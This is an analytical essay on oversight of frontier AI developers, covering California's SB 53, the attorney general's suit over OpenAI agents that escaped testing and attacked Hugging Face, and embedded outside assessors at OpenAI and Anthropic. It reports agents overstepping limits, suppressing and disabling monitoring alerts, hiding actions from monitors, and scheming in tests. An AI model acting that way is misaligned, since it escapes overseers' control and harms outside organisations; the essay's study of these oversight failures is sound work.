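OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that the new framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. That reply leaves open whether OpenAI had assessed each model's loss-of-control tier. Based on the published text, the Midas Project has the better argument about loss of control, though its case would be stronger if OpenAI had written "we will publish the tier".

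If the state treated each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million. OpenAI could probably avoid similar accusations in future by adding a short table to each system card. The table would give the public a little more information, but it would not necessarily change how OpenAI treats a model. The framework does not tie particular safeguards to particular tiers, so OpenAI could report a model as "Tier 2" and still release it as planned.

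Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the limits of the law to Fortune: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." SB 53 is well suited to catching a missing table, but much less so to catching a company that fills in the table without seriously asking whether its monitoring still works.

### The attorney general's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that it was the first suit by a state over cyberattacks by AI agents. In his announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

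The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both older than SB 53, but not SB 53 itself. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the nuisance law covers harms to a whole community or a considerable number of people. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice and so support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, but neither of the complaint's two claims depends on such a breach.

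The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and deliberately left out or removed protections. It also says that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

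These are allegations, but OpenAI later tested its new monitoring on records of the attack, and the results lend some support to the claim that the company could have caught the problem. They do not show that OpenAI was careless by the standards of the time.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the incidents are self-reported and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Nobody can say how alarming the figure is without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, how serious each case was and how many tests it ran. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information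 and redacted messages.

For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. The claim doesn't require OpenAI to have broken any promise, so a company with no safety framework could face it too.

### What the state wants from the court

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business, so a violation by both would cost $5,000. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, the total could be enormous.

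The other remedies could matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a court to order it to test and develop its models safely. Such an order could change what OpenAI does before its next release, which a fine under SB 53 would not directly do. But a judge would have to decide what safe testing means when experts disagree and the methods change every few months.

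The older laws also avoid some gaps in SB 53. Under them, Bonta doesn't need to show that the Frontier Governance Framework applied to an internal test, or that the Hugging Face attack met the definition of a critical safety incident.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He added that the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

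He has a point about other developers, since Anthropic's models have also gained access to outside systems without permission. But that would not excuse OpenAI if it misled its customers about its own precautions. When the suit was filed, no court had ruled on either claim.

### Safety statements as evidence

OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments that they could not break out of. Bonta calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also cites nearly a decade of warnings from OpenAI about AI-powered cyberattacks. The state can use these warnings to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger and that the attack was therefore foreseeable.

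The first argument weakens the protection that OpenAI gets from having two frameworks. Even if SB 53 doesn't make the Preparedness Framework binding, a company that advertises a voluntary policy and doesn't follow it may be deceiving its customers. Consumer law can also deal with vague promises better than SB 53 can, because it covers misleading statements even when the company hasn't broken a particular rule. Precise promises are still risky for a company, because a claim of constant oversight is easy to disprove, while a court may dismiss a claim to "take safety seriously" as something every company says.

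The second argument could discourage candour. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He cites its research, published a month later, finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI had promised in September to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Lawyers for other developers may now advise them to publish less.

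This drawback is real but easy to exaggerate. OpenAI is in trouble mainly because of what its agents did and what it had previously said about its precautions. A company that hid such incidents would still risk exposure by whistleblowers and victims, and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did. Courts and regulators could reduce the drawback by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a milder penalty.

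Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed a broader suit a few days before Bonta's. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't understand and can't reliably control.

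They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

The groups object to the development of these systems, so a company could not fully answer their suit by proving that it had kept every promise in its framework. Their case is more ambitious than Bonta's and probably harder to win, because a court can compare a company's precautions with what it told customers but has no obvious standard for deciding whether anyone should build these systems at all.

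### Rules that go beyond the company's own text

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies less freedom over what their frameworks contain. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories are expected to set criteria for how much risk they will accept, justify those criteria and hold back any model that doesn't meet them. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

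OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has to meet both California's and the EU's requirements, and it is somewhat more demanding as a result. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It also promises to write a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU code. SB 53 has no equivalent of either requirement. But OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, which is much weaker than a duty to have them test the model.

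The European approach still lets each company write the first draft of its own standard, but a regulator can judge whether that standard is good enough. SB 53 mainly lets California check whether the company followed it. Companies therefore gain less from vague wording under the European approach, because a regulator can object to a vague criterion before anyone has breached it. The effect depends largely on whether the regulator has the expertise and the will to object.

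Illinois's SB 315 instead requires annual independent audits from 2028. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. An auditor with enough access could examine test records, internal messages and sign-off dates to find out whether anyone used the evidence to make a decision. The Midas Project had to work from system cards and could not check any of this.

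An annual audit will often come months after a release, so it is more likely to improve the company's next release decision than to stop a bad one. A company with a vague framework will also pass every year if the auditor only checks whether the company followed it.

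## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Until Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, developers largely decide how closely outsiders may examine their work. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic let some outside assessors into their offices. Assessors can test what a model can do or how it behaves, review the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable, or check whether the developer followed its own rules. The last of these would show most directly whether a commitment governed a decision, but developers have been slowest to allow it.

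### Testing the model

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw chain of thought, so METR could see much more than an ordinary user. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR's main result, an estimate of how long a task the model could complete, also depended heavily on how METR chose to score the tests.

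Testers may also never see the version that customers get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. The UK AI Security Institute could not run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration. This left the public in much the same position as readers of the imaginary company Birch's report on an earlier version of its model.

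A developer that has seen the questions can also train its model for the test. MLCommons, an industry group, therefore runs its AILuminate benchmark privately and keeps some questions in reserve. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This protects the score from such training, but the developer still decides how the score affects the release.

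### Reviewing the developer's argument

Anthropic has let METR examine its reasoning as well as its models. In 2025 the company wrote a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage. In its review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but disputed part of the argument. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR still considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

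METR therefore agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly for a different reason, which was the model's limited abilities. That was a good reason for confidence in 2025, but it will stop being one as models improve, and the gap METR found would remain if Anthropic reused the argument for a much more capable model. METR's later review of the research section in the first Risk Report followed the same pattern.

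In Anthropic's response to the pilot reviews, the report team largely agreed with the reviews but did not share every concern. The team thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

METR (2026) then reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared the unredacted text and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR found the evidence generally well presented and clear, but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places. It also assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. This helps readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a weak argument.

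METR published this review on 12 March 2026, more than a month after Anthropic released the model. Like the first Risk Report, it came too late to affect the launch.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR to examine how its agents had behaved. Two METR employees investigated with Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases, who works at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

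OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, first to clear up questions about how it had put the data together and then to give them a more complete set. They spent six days on site in all. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

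OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies.

This left out OpenAI's decision to restart paused evaluations, the decision most relevant to its commitments. On 26 June, agents gained full administrator access to an internal software repository. OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July while it dealt with the vulnerability, switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, and approved a restart the next day. By 8 July agents were using the new copy to communicate, and on 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face. METR recorded the restart but had no mandate to ask who had approved it, on what evidence, or what finding would have kept the evaluations paused.

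OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except the general scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report contained over a hundred. METR could say at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text, and it said OpenAI had not.

METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and it acknowledged that this had influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It still stood by its substantive conclusions. Refusing payment did not make METR fully independent, because it still depended on OpenAI's goodwill for data and future invitations.

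METR and Redwood also each had one researcher testing OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied the researchers on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

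OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The exercise was worthwhile because it gave OpenAI specific faults to repair. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### The September pledges

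On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He used the phrase "employee-like access", and critics have held him to it since.

Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which NDTV Profit reported was voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant promise as a commitment to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Neither description specifies how much access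 the assessors must have, so a company could keep this promise with a much narrower arrangement than the two chief executives had offered.

The details were hard to negotiate. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, since the way a company trained a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of how the model might misbehave. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles for assessors that OpenAI published in September. One would give a developer time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it could delay a finding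 about the company's conduct until after the release it concerns.

In October, METR made its own proposal, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Ideally, assessors could use the company's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying the same questions would.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Otherwise, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

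Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Because the terms cover Anthropic's practices, METR could use them to check whether the company follows its own policy.

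METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that helped xAI with its private test, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

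Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access well but its authority poorly. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish and cannot order changes.

Even so, assessors can publish findings that are uncomfortable for the company. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR based this on internal data and staff interviews from a project that began well before the embedded arrangement, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

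The finding does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated research, because METR's baseline was the pace a year earlier, when AI was already helping, rather than the pace without AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had also concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training.

McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that describing exactly what drove the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the redactions affect the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether the threshold applies. McCandlish promised a separate report on where Anthropic stands under its policy. METR has supplied an independent measurement, but Anthropic will still decide whether the threshold applies.

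### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

Both linked their dismissals to contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without saying what he had done wrong, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked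 intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The three had written to the company's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor models. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

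The two accounts may be at least partly compatible. Someone whose job is to brief investigators can still break a rule about what to tell them. But OpenAI has not published the specifics, so outsiders cannot judge whether it enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being too helpful.

The dismissals could make future assessments less informative whichever account is right. An employee who has seen a colleague lose their job after talking to METR, and does not know which conversation was the problem, will probably say less. Clear written rules would help. Anthropic lets staff share information with METR unless it falls into one of a few listed categories, so an employee there can work out what is allowed without asking a manager.

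### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four assessors that study or test AI models. The first assessments concern training and internal use, and OpenAI says they complement its safety cases.

Apollo has the most clearly defined task. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims it will assess:

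1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. People could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These claims resemble the top layer of a safety case, with an outsider looking for rebuttals. They also depend on one another, because finding no subversion in tests or everyday use is much weaker evidence of its absence if the model can hide its reasoning. Apollo could refute the claim about internal use with one clear example, but it can never fully prove it.

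For the first stage, Apollo gets selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour. It will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

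The rules on talking to staff are tighter. Apollo may speak freely only with employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

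Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days. If the monitoring records show a gap, Apollo can publish the finding without OpenAI's help. If the engineer's word is the only evidence, OpenAI has to confirm the embarrassing fact itself, and if it refuses, readers will learn only that it declined to confirm something. Attestation is useful because employees can be mistaken and a formal statement commits the company to an answer, but it works worst for events that leave no record, such as a manager ignoring a warning.

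METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine the model at different stages. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this work is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

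Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. It can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The two organizations intend, but have not committed, to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results inform release decisions. Nothing else in the four agreements comes as close to examining whether evidence can change a decision at OpenAI.

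Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of what it learns.

### Is this employee-like access?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews matter because staff tell assessors what the assessors are missing. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

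Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which may affect the article's tone, but most of the terms it describes come from the companies' own announcements. Mowshowitz thought the four assessors were well chosen and the work valuable, but he noted that OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and that none of the four would check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

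OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

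Both sides describe the same terms fairly accurately. The access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records is substantial, and probably matters more than access to Slack for Apollo's questions about model behaviour. But an employee does not need permission to talk to most colleagues, so OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised. Access to Slack would matter much more to someone checking the company's conduct, because people discuss rushed tests and disputed decisions there.

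### What the assessors may still miss

Even with full access, outside assessors would face scientific limits. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo tested models for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Training models to reason about a rule against scheming cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in another, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). But OpenAI warned that the models had become better at recognising tests, which may have distorted the results. The researchers also relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

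Apollo plans to examine internal use as well as tests, which should help, since real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Rare behaviour is still easy to miss. If a model attempted subversion in one of every 50,000 tasks, a random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain no attempt about 82% of the time. Assessors can improve their chances of finding an attempt by starting with records that a monitor has flagged, but they are then likely to miss attempts that the monitor missed.

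In August, METR was limited instead by the volume of material, which was far too much for it to read. It delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents missed data, reported nonexistent differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed. Greenblatt said afterwards that researchers lack good ways to understand and oversee the aims of many agents working together.

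The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. Investigators would try to establish what motives drove the model's behaviour and how training had produced them. Assessors would learn things they can't learn from tests, but only after something has gone wrong.

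### Money, publication and power

The arrangements at the two companies differ most in what assessors can see and what they can publish.

| Assessor | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, at about the level of Anthropic's own risk teams | Its findings, without a veto but with redactions it may criticise |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
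| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and monitoring records, and listed staff | Two reports, with redactions and limits on what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests and related safety case documents | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some lessons, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience |

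The assessors also differ in how they are funded. METR refuses payment for independent assessments as a matter of policy, and Anthropic says its evaluators, like its Risk Report reviewers, should be financially independent of it. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Such work can be just as useful to OpenAI's engineers, but it gives the public less reason to be reassured.

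Both companies also choose their own assessors. An assessor that expects to be chosen again has a reason to be agreeable even if it is unpaid, as METR's account of its own drafting suggests. A public body or an industry fund could assign assessors instead. If developers keep choosing them, readers at least need to know how deep an assessment went. AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has proposed four levels of assurance to show this.

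None of these assessors can stop a release. They can report faults to the company, which often leads to repairs, and they can publish their findings, which makes the faults more embarrassing to ignore. OpenAI could give these findings more weight through the safety reviews it already requires at each stage. For instance, it could promise not to deploy a model internally until Apollo had reported on the four claims, and to respond publicly to any claim Apollo rejected. Altman could still approve the model, but he would have to overrule a specific finding. Because Apollo's first assessment takes four months, OpenAI would need a much shorter version for routine releases, or would have to apply the condition only to its most capable models.
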